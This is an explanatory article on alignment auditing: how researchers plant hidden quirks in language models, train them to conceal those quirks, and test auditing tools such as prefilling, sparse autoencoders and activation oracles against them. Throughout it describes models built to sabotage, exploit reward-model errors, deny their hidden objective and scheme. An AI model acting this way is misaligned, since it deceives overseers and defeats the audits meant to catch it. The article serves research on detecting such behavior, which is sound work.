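# How the way a test model is built affects which interpretability tools look useful

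## How models with planted behaviors are built and audited

A large language model can pick up habits that its developers did not intend or notice. It may flatter its users, slant its summaries of political questions, or write code that passes a test without solving the problem. Searching for such hidden or unintended behaviors is called alignment auditing, and AI companies now do some of it before they release a model. Auditors question the model and look through its training data. Some also use interpretability tools, which read or change the numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

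It is hard to test an auditing method on an ordinary model because nobody knows what hidden behaviors the model has. If an auditor finds nothing, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed a problem. Researchers therefore plant a behavior in a model and give the model to auditors who do not know what the behavior is. Since the researchers know the right answer, they can count how often each method leads to it. They call a model built this way a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology, and often call the planted behavior its *quirk*.

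In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such organisms with 14 different quirks to compare auditing tools. Companies also use models with planted behaviors to check their own audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained models to sabotage the AI company Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and ran the company's pre-release audit on them. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three sabotaging models and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

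Researchers plant a quirk in a model through their choice of training data, training method, base model, and any extra training that teaches the model not to reveal the quirk. Different choices can produce much the same behavior but leave different evidence. If the training data is full of plain descriptions of the quirk, a tool that searches the data will look excellent, but it may be useless on a model that developed an unwanted behavior by accident. Published rankings of tools therefore depend partly on how the test models were built, and researchers disagree about how much.

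### One quirk, several recipes

One of the AuditBench quirks is opposition to AI regulation. A model with this quirk expresses skepticism toward regulation when a conversation turns to specific AI legislation. To plant it, Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and gave it a fictional identity, PRISM-4 from Nexus Research. At test time, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) supplies this identity without mentioning the quirk. The researchers planted the quirk through narrow fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on data focused on one subject or behavior. They froze Llama's original weights and trained only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter.

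Synthetic-document fine-tuning (SDF) teaches the quirk by description. Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's models, first wrote a fictional back story in which researchers discover the quirk in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts on how it shows itself. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, turned this material into 40,000 documents, and Llama then trained on them. One document might contain a passage like this invented one:

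> In July 2025, policy analysts asked PRISM-4 to summarize a state bill that would require AI developers to report serious accidents. The summary listed four burdens on small companies and no benefits. PRISM-4 summarized a food-safety bill of the same length evenhandedly. When the analysts asked whether it was biased against AI regulation, it denied this.

The documents don't show the model how to answer a user. The model learns facts about PRISM-4 from them much as it learned facts about the world from web pages, and once the system prompt identifies it as PRISM-4, its answers start to fit the description. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured the depth of implanted beliefs and found that SDF often, but not always, produces beliefs they consider genuine. For an auditor, the wording of the documents matters at least as much as the depth of the belief. The AuditBench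 prompt specifies text that is "extremely clear about the observed quirk, with minimal padding", so an SDF organism has trained on many thousands of explicit statements of its own quirk.

Transcript distillation (TD) trains a model on example conversations that show the quirk. A version of Claude Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only for helpfulness played PRISM-4 under instructions to show the quirk, while other models invented scenarios and acted as the user. In an invented example, a user who runs a small software firm asks for a summary of a bill on mandatory safety audits. The assistant explains the bill correctly, then remarks that such audits tend to entrench large companies and that lawmakers rarely understand the technology. When the user asks about benefits, the assistant mentions one and qualifies it heavily. Llama trained on 3,000 conversations of this kind and 3,000 ordinary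 ones, which keep its behavior normal elsewhere. Some scenarios are close to ones that call for the quirk but should not trigger it, which helps mark its boundary. The model is trained to predict only the assistant's words. Every transcript may contain the word "regulation", but none has to state that PRISM-4 opposes AI regulation.

Preference training uses examples of better and worse answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each example consists of a prompt and two replies. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, using the model's probabilities before this stage as the reference point. For the regulation quirk, a hypothetical example could pair a slanted summary of the audit bill, marked as preferred, with a balanced one, marked as rejected. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single replies, each labeled good or bad, instead of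 pairs.

AuditBench uses preference training only for concealment, but preference training can also plant the behavior. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used DPO for this when they rebuilt an older organism whose hidden objective was to exploit errors in the automated graders that score chatbots during training. For each prompt they sampled six replies, used a classifier to count the exploits in each, and paired the two that had the most with the two that had the fewest. They also tried training the model to imitate the replies with the most exploits. Imitation increased the use of exploits that appeared in the training replies but reduced the use of five others held back as a test, whereas DPO increased both. The team suspects this is partly because its data filter let through replies that passed up a held-back exploit,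 which may have taught the imitating model to avoid it.

Many organisms admit to their quirk when asked, especially the SDF ones, so an auditor would need no tools to find it. Concealment training, which the AuditBench paper calls adversarial training, teaches them not to admit it. The AuditBench team had one model devise ways to make Claude, again playing PRISM-4, confess, and had another rewrite the replies that revealed the quirk. In an invented example, the questioner claims to be an engineer running diagnostics and forces the reply to begin with a fake debugging log that announces the model's "primary directive". The original reply goes on to say that the directive is to cast doubt on AI legislation. The rewritten reply keeps the forced opening but continues with something bland about clear and accurate help.

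The milder variant trains the organism to imitate the cleaned replies through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The stronger variant uses KTO, with cleaned replies as good examples and confessions as bad ones, so training directly penalizes any mention of the quirk. Both variants mix in 1,000 conversations that display the quirk, so that the model keeps it but stops talking about it. The earlier training data also encourages some concealment. The instructions used to generate the TD transcripts tell Claude to deny any special programming, and the SDF back stories describe a PRISM-4 that does not admit to its quirk.

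Two measurements show whether the recipe worked. The quirk expression rate is the share of responses to relevant prompts that show the quirk. For AuditBench, one model wrote 50 scenarios per organism meant to elicit the quirk, and another scored the replies on a ten-point scale, where five or more counted as showing the quirk. The confession rate is the share of responses in which the organism describes its hidden behavior. Every AuditBench organism expressed its quirk more strongly than plain Llama, even after concealment training. Combining the two planting recipes with the two kinds of concealment training gives four versions of each of the 14 quirks, for a total of 56 models.

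### The tools

An auditor with no extra tools can still write a system prompt and hold a long conversation with the model. AuditBench treats this as the default and adds one tool at a time. Black-box tools need only the model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its weights or its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer inside the model.

With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and the model finishes it. An opening such as "I know I have the following biases:" makes a refusal an unnatural continuation.

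In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Concealment training mostly concerns what the assistant may reveal, so the messages the model writes as the user may still reflect its training data. For example, a model organism with the regulation quirk might keep producing users who want to talk about AI bills.

In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and gives the model the beginning of a raw text, which the model continues as it would a web page. In a variant called third-person sampling, the text describes an assistant's strange behavior and stops just before the explanation.

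All three techniques depend on good prompts, so AuditBench also has scaffolded versions, in which an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and the auditor receives every result. AuditBench also includes Petri, an automated auditor that expands short seed instructions into long, probing conversations and scores them for worrying or bizarre behavior.

Data search examines a model's training data rather than the model itself. Keyword search finds exact words, and semantic search finds passages with similar meaning by comparing numerical representations of the text. Both methods require access to the training data, which outsiders seldom have.

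A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. People or other models label each feature based on the text that activates it. In AuditBench, the auditor receives the strongest features on 50 generic prompts, after a filter removes features that only reflect syntax and positions where the features share no theme.

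A language model normally converts only its last layer's activations into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer to show what the model would have predicted at that stage. A word predicted at a middle layer but not at the last can be a clue to something the model suppresses.

To steer a model, the researcher records its activations on two contrasting texts, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, subtracts one set from the other, and adds the difference to the model's activations as it replies. The AuditBench tool shows the auditor the normal and steered replies side by side.

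An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated one on a model trained to play the game Taboo, in which the model had to lead the user to a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle identified both the model's goal and the word. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, in which case a careful reader of the text could do as well.

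Model diffing compares a model's outputs or activations with those of a reference version, usually the model before fine-tuning, so the auditor needs access to both versions. AuditBench did not include model diffing in its comparison of tools, but used it to check some of the finished model organisms for side effects.

### From a success rate to a ranking

Human auditors are few, and they cannot audit the same organism again once they know its hidden behavior. AuditBench replaces them with an investigator agent, a language model that uses the tools by itself. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the organism until the agent has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submits ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Another model compares the guesses with the true description, and the run succeeds if at least one is correct. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination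 of organism and tool, and the success rate is the share of runs that succeeded.

On the regulation quirk, in the version with documents and the milder concealment training, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE output added, and 14 with an activation oracle. This ranking for one organism is rough, because at a true success rate of 50 percent the standard error over 16 runs is about 12 percentage points. Averaging over all 56 organisms gives 896 runs per tool and a much steadier figure, but the runs cover only 14 quirks, so the effective sample is smaller than 896.

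The score reflects both the tool and the agent, so a good tool scores badly if the agent neglects it. The average also depends on the mix of organisms. Suppose that tool A succeeds in 80 percent of runs on document-trained organisms and 20 percent on transcript-trained ones, while tool B succeeds in 45 percent on both. In a benchmark with three document-trained organisms for every transcript-trained one, A averages 65 percent and B averages 45. If the proportions are reversed, A averages 35 percent and B still averages 45. This is a ranking reversal, in which two tools change places when the recipe changes. A harder recipe that halved both tools' scores would not change their ranking, so a developer could still use that ranking to choose a tool.

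### The 2025 hidden-objective game

Early in 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic hid an objective in a model and asked four human teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. Sheshadri, Gupta and their co-authors later rebuilt that model.

To train a chatbot, companies have people rate sample replies. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and companies then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. The test model's hidden objective was to do what reward models score highly, even where people would not. The researchers called this reward model sycophancy.

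Sheshadri and colleagues, who replicated the recipe, describe three stages. The model first trained on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, which the documents attribute to a fictional Oxford study. The documents claim, for example, that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, numbers with needless decimal places, and answers that end by recommending a film. In the second stage, the model learned to act on most of the biases, first by imitating sample replies and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the replies it produces. In the third, it learned to hide the objective. The documents had already given it a reason to do so, since one of the 52 biases is that reward models give very low scores to replies that trace a chatbot's behavior to flaws in its training.

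The teams did not have the same tools or access. According to one reader's published notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, only teams one and two could use SAEs, and team four could only query the model, without access to its weights or training data. These notes are secondhand, and four teams would be too few to rank tools anyway. A human auditing game like this shows that an audit can succeed, but it gives little evidence about which tool was responsible.

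Anthropic's auditing agents made the exercise repeatable. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) describes three, each with a different job. One designed tests for a behavior that a researcher had specified, and 88 percent of its runs produced a test that could tell models with the behavior from models without it. Another held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted quirks, though a human then had to review the transcripts it flagged. The third, the investigator, played the hidden-objective game with chat, data search and interpretability tools, including SAE features. In one episode, the interpretability tools led it to suspect that the model over-recommended bottled water, and when it asked for travel advice on Switzerland, the model suggested packing bottled water.

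The investigator won 13 percent of its games under what its builders call realistic conditions. It typically failed by fixing on an early hypothesis and collecting support for it, and it also struggled to keep track of long investigations. When the team ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer loop pool their findings, the solve rate rose to 42 percent. The organism was the same, so a success rate depends a good deal on how the auditor organizes the work. The team warns that its results may be unrepresentative because it developed and tested its agents on the same organism.

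Bricken and colleagues single out interpretability tools and semantic search as the keys to winning this game, but the way the model was built matters here. The researchers planted the objective partly through documents that spell it out, and semantic search over the training data can find those documents. The SAE in the original game had a similar advantage because, according to the replication, it was also trained on the synthetic documents. An auditor looking for a bad habit that emerged from ordinary training would have no documents like the fictional Oxford study to find.

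Anthropic's released log of one 781-turn investigator run shows how much data search can matter. Around turn 30, the agent attributed the model's behavior to a commercial bias from reward-model training. At turn 126, a search of the data returned more than 175 matches and the name of the fictional study, and the agent changed its explanation within a few turns. At turn 606, semantic search found descriptions of more than 25 further behaviors. The tools in the log include several forms of chat, prefilling, raw text completion and two kinds of data search, but no interpretability tools. The final report lists 139 behaviors, far more than the 52 biases in the documents, and some of them, such as a fondness for "fun facts", could describe almost any chatbot. It also attributes the whole pattern to fabricated training content in general, which is a vaguer diagnosis than reward model sycophancy.

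The December 2025 replication by Sheshadri and colleagues offers a partial check, because it kept the original objective and documents but used Llama instead of Anthropic's own model and DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Before concealment training, user persona sampling and third-person sampling both brought out the objective. After it, the success rates of both methods fell to nearly zero, whereas in the original organism user persona sampling had still revealed reward-model biases in 1.2 percent of samples and third-person sampling in 11.4 percent. Too many things differ between the two organisms to say which one explains the different results, but third-person sampling would have looked more useful to an auditor who had tried it only on the original.

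An SAE trained without the synthetic documents still had a feature that became active when the rebuilt model exploited a bias, for example by quoting a country's population or urging the user to vote. The feature also became active on the synthetic documents. In ordinary Llama, it responds to chemistry terms and to writing about technology, including machine learning. The replication team knew what they had planted when they looked for the feature. They did not run an auditing game, and they say they do not know whether a blind auditor would have found the objective through this feature.

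A 2026 study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, gave agents natural-language autoencoders, a newer white-box tool that renders activations as written text. These agents identified the root cause of the original organism's behavior more effectively than agents with baseline tools, and they could do so without the training data. The study also kept that data out of the tool's own training, so looking the objective up does not explain the result. However, the organism learned its objective partly from documents that describe it, and a tool that puts activations into words may do especially well on a model trained this way.

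## Three views of what the tool rankings show

Published comparisons disagree about which tools are best. On AuditBench, averaged over all 56 organisms, the investigator agent found the quirk in about 52 to 58 percent of runs with scaffolded black-box tools and in 35.5 percent with chat alone. White-box tools helped on some organisms and hurt on others. By contrast, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a white-box tool that compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. This agent was more than twice as good at naming the broad subject of the training as agents that could only ask questions.

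Neither result necessarily holds for a model whose bad behavior nobody planted. Some researchers argue that planting a behavior makes the tools that find it look better than they are. Others hold that planted behaviors make a fair test as long as researchers plant them in many different ways. A third view is that current tests make white-box tools look less useful than they are, because the test models do not hide their behavior well enough.

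These views do not belong to separate groups of people. Abhay Sheshadri of the AuditBench team commented on a draft of the essay arguing against narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues, whose results provide much of the support for that argument, still want to use model organisms.

### Planting flatters the tools

The argument has four steps:

1. Planting a behavior through narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in the model that ordinary training does not leave.
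2. Some tools owe much of their success to these traces, and other tools owe less.
3. A habit that a model picks up in ordinary training lacks such traces, or has much fainter ones.
4. A ranking of tools on planted behaviors may therefore fail to carry over to the habits that auditors worry about.

The fullest support for steps 1 and 3 comes from *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025), a short essay about safety research in general. It lists several differences between narrow fine-tuning and what AI companies do, which is to pretrain a model on the internet and then train it further on a diverse mixture of data and tasks.

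One is underspecification. Training pushes a model to reduce its errors on the training data. When all the data concerns one subject, training doesn't constrain the model's behavior elsewhere, so strange behavior can appear that broader training would have corrected. They give emergent misalignment as an example, in which a model trained on insecure code misbehaves in conversations unrelated to code. An auditor who notices such a side effect might follow it to the planted behavior or waste a whole run on it.

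The difference that matters most for auditing is salience. A model trained on a single subject may overrepresent it internally, so that the subject influences the model where it normally would not come up. Slocum found this when he implanted false facts in models to build test cases for auditing. The false facts sometimes appeared in the models' outputs in situations only loosely related to them, and he concluded that this salience made the auditing problem too easy. Minder and Dumas then tried the logit lens on the models and saw signs of the false fact even before anyone had asked a relevant question. This informal, unpublished check led to their later study. When Cloud and Slocum mixed generic data into the training documents, the new models still believed the false fact, and it seemed less salient. They call this "a better approximation to the naturally arising behaviors we want to audit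 for".

Cloud and Slocum also suspect that narrow fine-tuning produces fragile learning, which holds up less well when the context changes and transfers less to related tasks. In a reply, a researcher who worked on a study of password-locked models agreed. These models show a skill only when the prompt contains a password, and the study measured how many training examples it takes to restore the skill. The researcher's team had compared a toy model trained from scratch with a fine-tuned one, and the fine-tuned one was more fragile. The researcher's best guess was that the published numbers of examples were too low by a factor of 2 to 10, but not by more than 100.

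The essay's list ends with four differences that it names but doesn't discuss: interactions between kinds of data, the order in which a model learns things, the internal state of the training algorithm, and the use of LoRA adapters. AuditBench organisms differ from ordinary models in several of these ways. The transcript recipe mixes in ordinary conversations, while the document recipe contains only text about PRISM-4. If salience is the main problem, it should distort results on the document-trained organisms more.

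These differences do not all favor the same tools. Salience helps a tool that reads activations, but it also helps an auditor who just chats with the model, because Slocum's models sometimes brought up the false facts unprompted. Fragility may make questioning less effective, because a planted quirk that disappears when the auditor changes the wording is easier to miss in ordinary conversation than a robust habit. Cloud and Slocum do not discuss tool rankings. They show most directly that scores on planted behaviors may be too high, which would change a ranking only if some tools gained more than others.

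This makes step 2 the crux of the argument. The best evidence for it is the result from Minder and colleagues, whose tool did far better than questioning on the kind of organism that Cloud and Slocum describe. Sheshadri and colleagues list the result among the limitations of AuditBench and say that their organisms may be easier to audit than models in which a worrying behavior emerges more diffusely. In its blog summary of AuditBench, Anthropic says that white-box tools can help, "but primarily on easier targets".

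But black-box tools can also depend on traces of the training data. Scaffolded text completion, which has the organism continue a raw document, was particularly effective on AuditBench organisms trained on raw documents. One of the transcript-trained organisms gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. When the agent had it write users' messages, it kept producing users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations were full of them. A model that had become partial to Anthropic staff by accident might have no such conversations to reproduce. The argument therefore casts doubt on any tool that works by recovering the training data, whether black-box or white-box.

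Step 3 is the hardest to test because it concerns models whose faults nobody knows. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, which suggests that ordinary training does not leave the same kind of trace. But chat training is a large change that developers intend, and an accidental fault might leave a different kind of trace.

Cloud and Slocum also allow that when researchers understand a phenomenon well, they can study it through narrow fine-tuning and still expect the result to hold elsewhere. Their example is subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated data. The theory of subliminal learning covers other kinds of training under certain conditions, but there is no comparable theory of why one auditing tool beats another.

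Another exception is that some real products are narrow fine-tunes. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data and deploy the result. An auditor checking one of those models may well find the same traces as in a model organism, so the rankings could be about right for that job. Even the training that companies give their own models after pretraining is probably much narrower than pretraining. One commenter went further, writing that every training technique except pretraining on web text is narrow, and that the same oddities show up in frontier models. The reply was that this is a matter of degree, and that researchers' fine-tuning is narrower still.

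The conclusion in step 4 is only that rankings *may* fail to carry over, and the argument's defenders claim no more than that. Cloud and Slocum advise researchers to compare their research goal with the listed differences, and to check whether an effect survives when they add the training data to a broader mix. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model keeps the planted behavior. They remain optimistic about organisms built under harder and more realistic constraints.

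### A fair test, if researchers vary the recipe

Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023) made the case for studying planted behaviors in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They wrote that there was almost no strong empirical evidence for the failures that worried them most, in which an AI system tricks its training process or the people who operate it. A model that is very good at deception will evade the methods meant to detect it, so researchers cannot use such a model to tell whether their methods work. The paper therefore proposes starting with models known to be deceptive, either because researchers designed the models that way or because they built in a way to check.

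One such check is a secret scratchpad. The model writes its reasoning before it answers, and researchers remove that reasoning before the answer is scored in training. Training then puts no direct pressure on the model to make its reasoning look innocent, and researchers can read the reasoning to find out why the model behaved as it did.

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to use these model organisms to test safety methods, including interpretability tools. They asked which methods catch deception that researchers know is there, and which seem most effective. If a method succeeds, researchers look for a subtler organism that it misses, and if it fails, they have a concrete case to improve it on. A ranking of tools would therefore hold only until someone built a harder organism. In a later talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compared the work to mouse studies and described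 model organisms as test cases for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

The 2023 proposal also ranks organisms by realism. At the lowest level, researchers train or prompt a model to do the undesirable thing, which shows only that the model can do it. At the second level, the failure appears by itself, but in a setup that makes it likely, for example because an exploit is easy to find. At the third, the failure appears in normal training, and at the highest, it appears even though the developers tried to prevent it. Researchers are supposed to start at the lowest level and gradually give the model less help.

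The proposal illustrates this with a model that behaves well in training and badly after release. At first, researchers prompt the model to pursue a hostile goal and label each conversation as training or deployment. In later versions, they train the model to behave the same way without the prompt, or remove the labels so that the model has to infer from the text whether it is in training or deployment.

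By this standard, the AuditBench organisms rank lowest, since the researchers trained each one to show its quirk. That would be a serious weakness if the goal were to estimate how often models become misaligned. In a reply to *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one reader doubted that organisms, at least in the early stages, give strong evidence of how things will go in the wild, but expected more from the later stages. For a test of tools, it doesn't matter whether a quirk such as opposition to AI regulation would arise naturally, as long as the planted version is represented inside the model in roughly the way a natural one would be. According to the trace argument, planted quirks don't meet that condition.

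Hubinger and colleagues anticipated the objection. They called it "a real risk" that researchers might produce misalignment through a different mechanism from the one that would produce it in practice, so that lessons about fixing it might not carry over. Their answer was to produce misalignment in many different ways and look for findings that hold across all of them.

Sheshadri and colleagues apply the same reasoning to auditing tools. Nobody knows which recipe best matches the difficulty of auditing future frontier models, so they recommend testing a tool against many kinds of organism, warning that a single-recipe benchmark could create false confidence. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ways of planting the same quirks. Its authors treat each organism as one sample from a wide range of possible constructions and advise against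 reading much into any single model. They recommend that benchmarks vary the training objective, the data mixture and the base model, and report how strongly each organism shows its quirk.

Varying the recipe lets researchers test explanations for a tool's success. For example, an activation oracle might do well only because document-trained organisms are full of statements about themselves. To test this, researchers can plant the same quirk through example conversations and see whether the oracle keeps its lead. If it does, the explanation was wrong, and if not, they have learned what the oracle depends on. Researchers can't make this comparison with ordinary models, which have no known answer, or with human teams, which can audit an organism only once.

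However, varied recipes can share a flaw. All four AuditBench recipes start from a finished chat model and train in a quirk using text that other models wrote for the purpose. If that common procedure makes a quirk easier to find, a ranking could hold across all four recipes and still be wrong about a model whose quirk developed during its main training. Adding more recipes of the same kind would make the ranking look more secure without fixing this problem. Szablewski and colleagues partly addressed it by altering the data in one stage of a model's original post-training, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else in that stage.

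Planted traces might also be more realistic than they seem. Cloud and Slocum suggest that a tendency to scheme (to pursue a hidden goal while appearing cooperative) may be salient even when the model is not scheming, and could also be fragile. They do not argue the point at length, but one plausible reason is that a model with a hidden goal may need to consider in many conversations whether anyone is watching. Its internal activity might show this even when the conversation is about something else. An organism that is always "thinking" about its quirk would then be a reasonable stand-in for a schemer, though a poor one for a model with a mild bias it never reasons about.

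The researcher who replied about password-locked models made a related point about experiments that use synthetic documents. This commenter thought high salience might be acceptable, since future models will easily recall facts that experimenters now have to make salient artificially. But the commenter worried that experimenters choose which facts to make salient, and that other facts might have changed the model's behavior.

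### Current tests undersell white-box tools

On AuditBench the best black-box tools beat every white-box tool, but one view is that this result is misleading as evidence against interpretability. A model that hides a goal well behaves like a harmless model whenever an auditor is watching, so questioning cannot expose it. Its internal computations should still differ from a harmless model's, because they must include some process that determines when to hide the goal. Test models do not hide their goals this well, and skillful questioning exposes many of them. A benchmark built from them therefore overstates how useful questioning would be, relative to white-box tools, on the models that matter most, which are those that hide their goals well.

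Several works support parts of this. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that tests for deception were "basically only behavioral" and that a deceptive model would change its behavior to avoid detection. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, says more mildly that studying inputs and outputs alone may not reveal every dangerous behavior. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that any finite set of behavioral tests leaves some uncertainty about whether a model is aligned, because a model that behaves well only under test conditions can produce the same record as one that always behaves well. Recording the model's internal states along with its answers could help tell the two apart, but the paper does not claim that current interpretability tools can do this.

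Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the reason for the step about internals, which is that in theory the internal algorithms behind deceptive and honest behavior should differ. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that black-box monitoring cannot reach knowledge that a model holds but does not express, and that white-box methods can reach it through the model's own representations. These works are about detecting deception and draw no conclusion about benchmark rankings. Nobody appears to have published the full argument.

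Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, come closest. They begin with the opposite worry, that tests may give white-box tools too much credit. If an auditor could have learned a model's behavior by asking it, a white-box tool that seems to help may only be doing the job of a better question. They call this the elicitation confounder, and they put a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let D be the record of questions and answers, V any explanation that the model gives of itself, and W the output of the white-box tool. The auditor then has to predict the model's answer Y to a new input X. If A stands for the accuracy of the best possible prediction from the information in brackets, then:

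A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The quantity I on the right is conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the tool's output adds about the model's answer once the auditor has the record, the explanation and the new input. If the model explains itself fully and truthfully, the tool's output adds no information, so I is zero and the best possible accuracy does not improve. If I is 0.02 (in natural-logarithm units), the tool can raise that accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

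The formula makes the argument about hiding more precise. When a model lies or refuses to explain itself, V becomes useless and the limit on a tool's gain can rise. But this is only an upper limit, because the tool can still miss a secret that the model keeps from the questioner. The formula also assumes an ideal auditor who extracts all the information in the record. A real agent overlooks things, so a white-box tool might help it even where the limit is zero, by pointing out something it should have noticed.

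To test this, Zhong and colleagues trained some models to explain their hidden decision rule truthfully, some not to explain it, and some to confidently give a false one. Questioning did at least as well as every white-box method on the truthful models. On the other two kinds, methods that trace a decision back to parts of the input gained 3 to 5 percentage points, while the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. The results are in the predicted direction, but the gain is small and limited to one family of tools.

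Some researchers also object to the argument itself. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, rejects the idea that interpretability is the one reliable way to detect deception. He thinks the idea often comes from holding black-box methods to a standard that interpretability does not meet either, and he would use interpretability as one component among several. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that a tool may find a feature that only *recognizes* deception, for example in a story the model is reading, and plays no part in causing the model to deceive.

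AuditBench raises a further doubt about the argument, because white-box tools did slightly worse on average than plain chat on its models with stronger concealment training. Supporters could reply that a model trained only not to mention its quirk is very different from one that works out for itself when to hide. That reply is reasonable, but it means that no AuditBench result could count against the argument, so supporters need another model organism whose results could.

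White-box tools might also score too low because their output isn't packaged well enough for the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw white-box output is too long and noisy for an agent to use directly, and their SAE and activation oracle tools needed several rounds of filtering. The three best tools on the benchmark were all scaffolded, and the unscaffolded versions did no better than plain chat. The team expects further work on its tools to improve the agent's results. A ranking like this one therefore depends on how well each tool is packaged as well as how much it can detect, and better packaging could change the ranking without any change in the organisms.

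### A reversal, a shrinking gap and a common fall

These arguments lead to different predictions, and "the ranking doesn't carry over" is too vague to distinguish them. Suppose tool A reads a model's activations and tool B sends the model many prompts. On an easy recipe, A finds the quirk in 80 percent of runs and B in 50 percent. The invented figures below show what might happen on a harder recipe.

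| What happens | A, easy recipe | B, easy recipe | A, hard recipe | B, hard recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 80 | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| Shrinking gap | 80 | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Common fall | 80 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

If the ranking reverses, a developer who chose A based on the easy recipe chose wrongly. If the gap shrinks, A is still better, but a lead of 5 points may not justify giving auditors access to the model's internals, especially when they come from outside the company. If both tools' scores fall equally, A was the right choice and its lead is as large as before, but the developer would be wrong to think that a clean audit means as much as it did on the easy recipe.

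That mistake can matter more than the choice of tool. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden bad behavior, and tool A never raises a false alarm. If A catches 80 percent of such behaviors, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If A catches only 50 percent, the chance is still above 5 percent. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was unsure whether current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later. Ranking the tools cannot remove that doubt, because it is about how high they score.

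In practice it is hard to tell these outcomes apart. On AuditBench, each tool gets 224 runs per recipe. For success rates near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between two tools is almost 5 percentage points, even if every run counts as independent. A measured lead of 5 points on one recipe could therefore easily reflect a tie or a small reversal. Gaps also tend to close when every tool does badly. On AuditBench's hardest recipe, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, so those results can hardly show which tool is better. A gap can also shrink by one measure and not by another. If a hard recipe halved both scores, A would fall to 40 and B to 25. The gap in points would be half as large, but A would still succeed 1.6 times as often as B.

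If planting makes the tools look better than they are, performance should fall the most for tools that rely on its traces when those traces are removed. Their lead could reverse or only shrink, depending on how much of their success came from the traces. If current tests understate how useful white-box tools are, the ranking should reverse in the other direction, with black-box tools ahead on organisms that answer questions carelessly and white-box tools ahead on organisms that hide well. Both could be true. A white-box tool might benefit from traces that a real model would lack, yet be at a disadvantage because the test organisms are too easy to question, and a benchmark score would show only the net effect. Researchers who favor varied recipes don't need to predict the outcome, because they can measure it as the recipe changes, provided that at least one recipe is close to the real case.

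### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions about evidence:

- Why does narrow training leave readable traces, and can researchers remove them without removing the behavior? If mixing in other data is enough, the trace argument is a complaint about careless recipes. If it is not, the problem goes deeper.
- Does the recipe still matter when two organisms show a quirk equally often? A stronger quirk is easier to find with almost any tool, so part of the difference between recipes might be a difference in strength. Benchmark builders would then need to match quirk expression rates more than they would need to multiply recipes.
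- Does deliberate concealment favor tools that read a model's internals, or does it weaken them along with questioning?
- Which tools find behaviors that nobody planted? Audits of ordinary models are the only direct evidence on whether such behaviors leave the kinds of clues that the tools learned to find on model organisms.

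## Why narrow training leaves traces that simple tools can read

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that training a model on thousands of documents about baking cakes changes how it processes text on other subjects too. When the fine-tuned model and the original read the same random web page, their activations differ slightly, and the difference points toward baking. An auditor who has both models can read this difference without knowing what to ask the fine-tuned model.

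### Reading the difference

Minder and colleagues call their method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). The fine-tuned model and the original both read 10,000 web texts unrelated to the training. For each text, the auditor records the activations at the middle layer on the first five tokens and subtracts the original's from the fine-tuned model's:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

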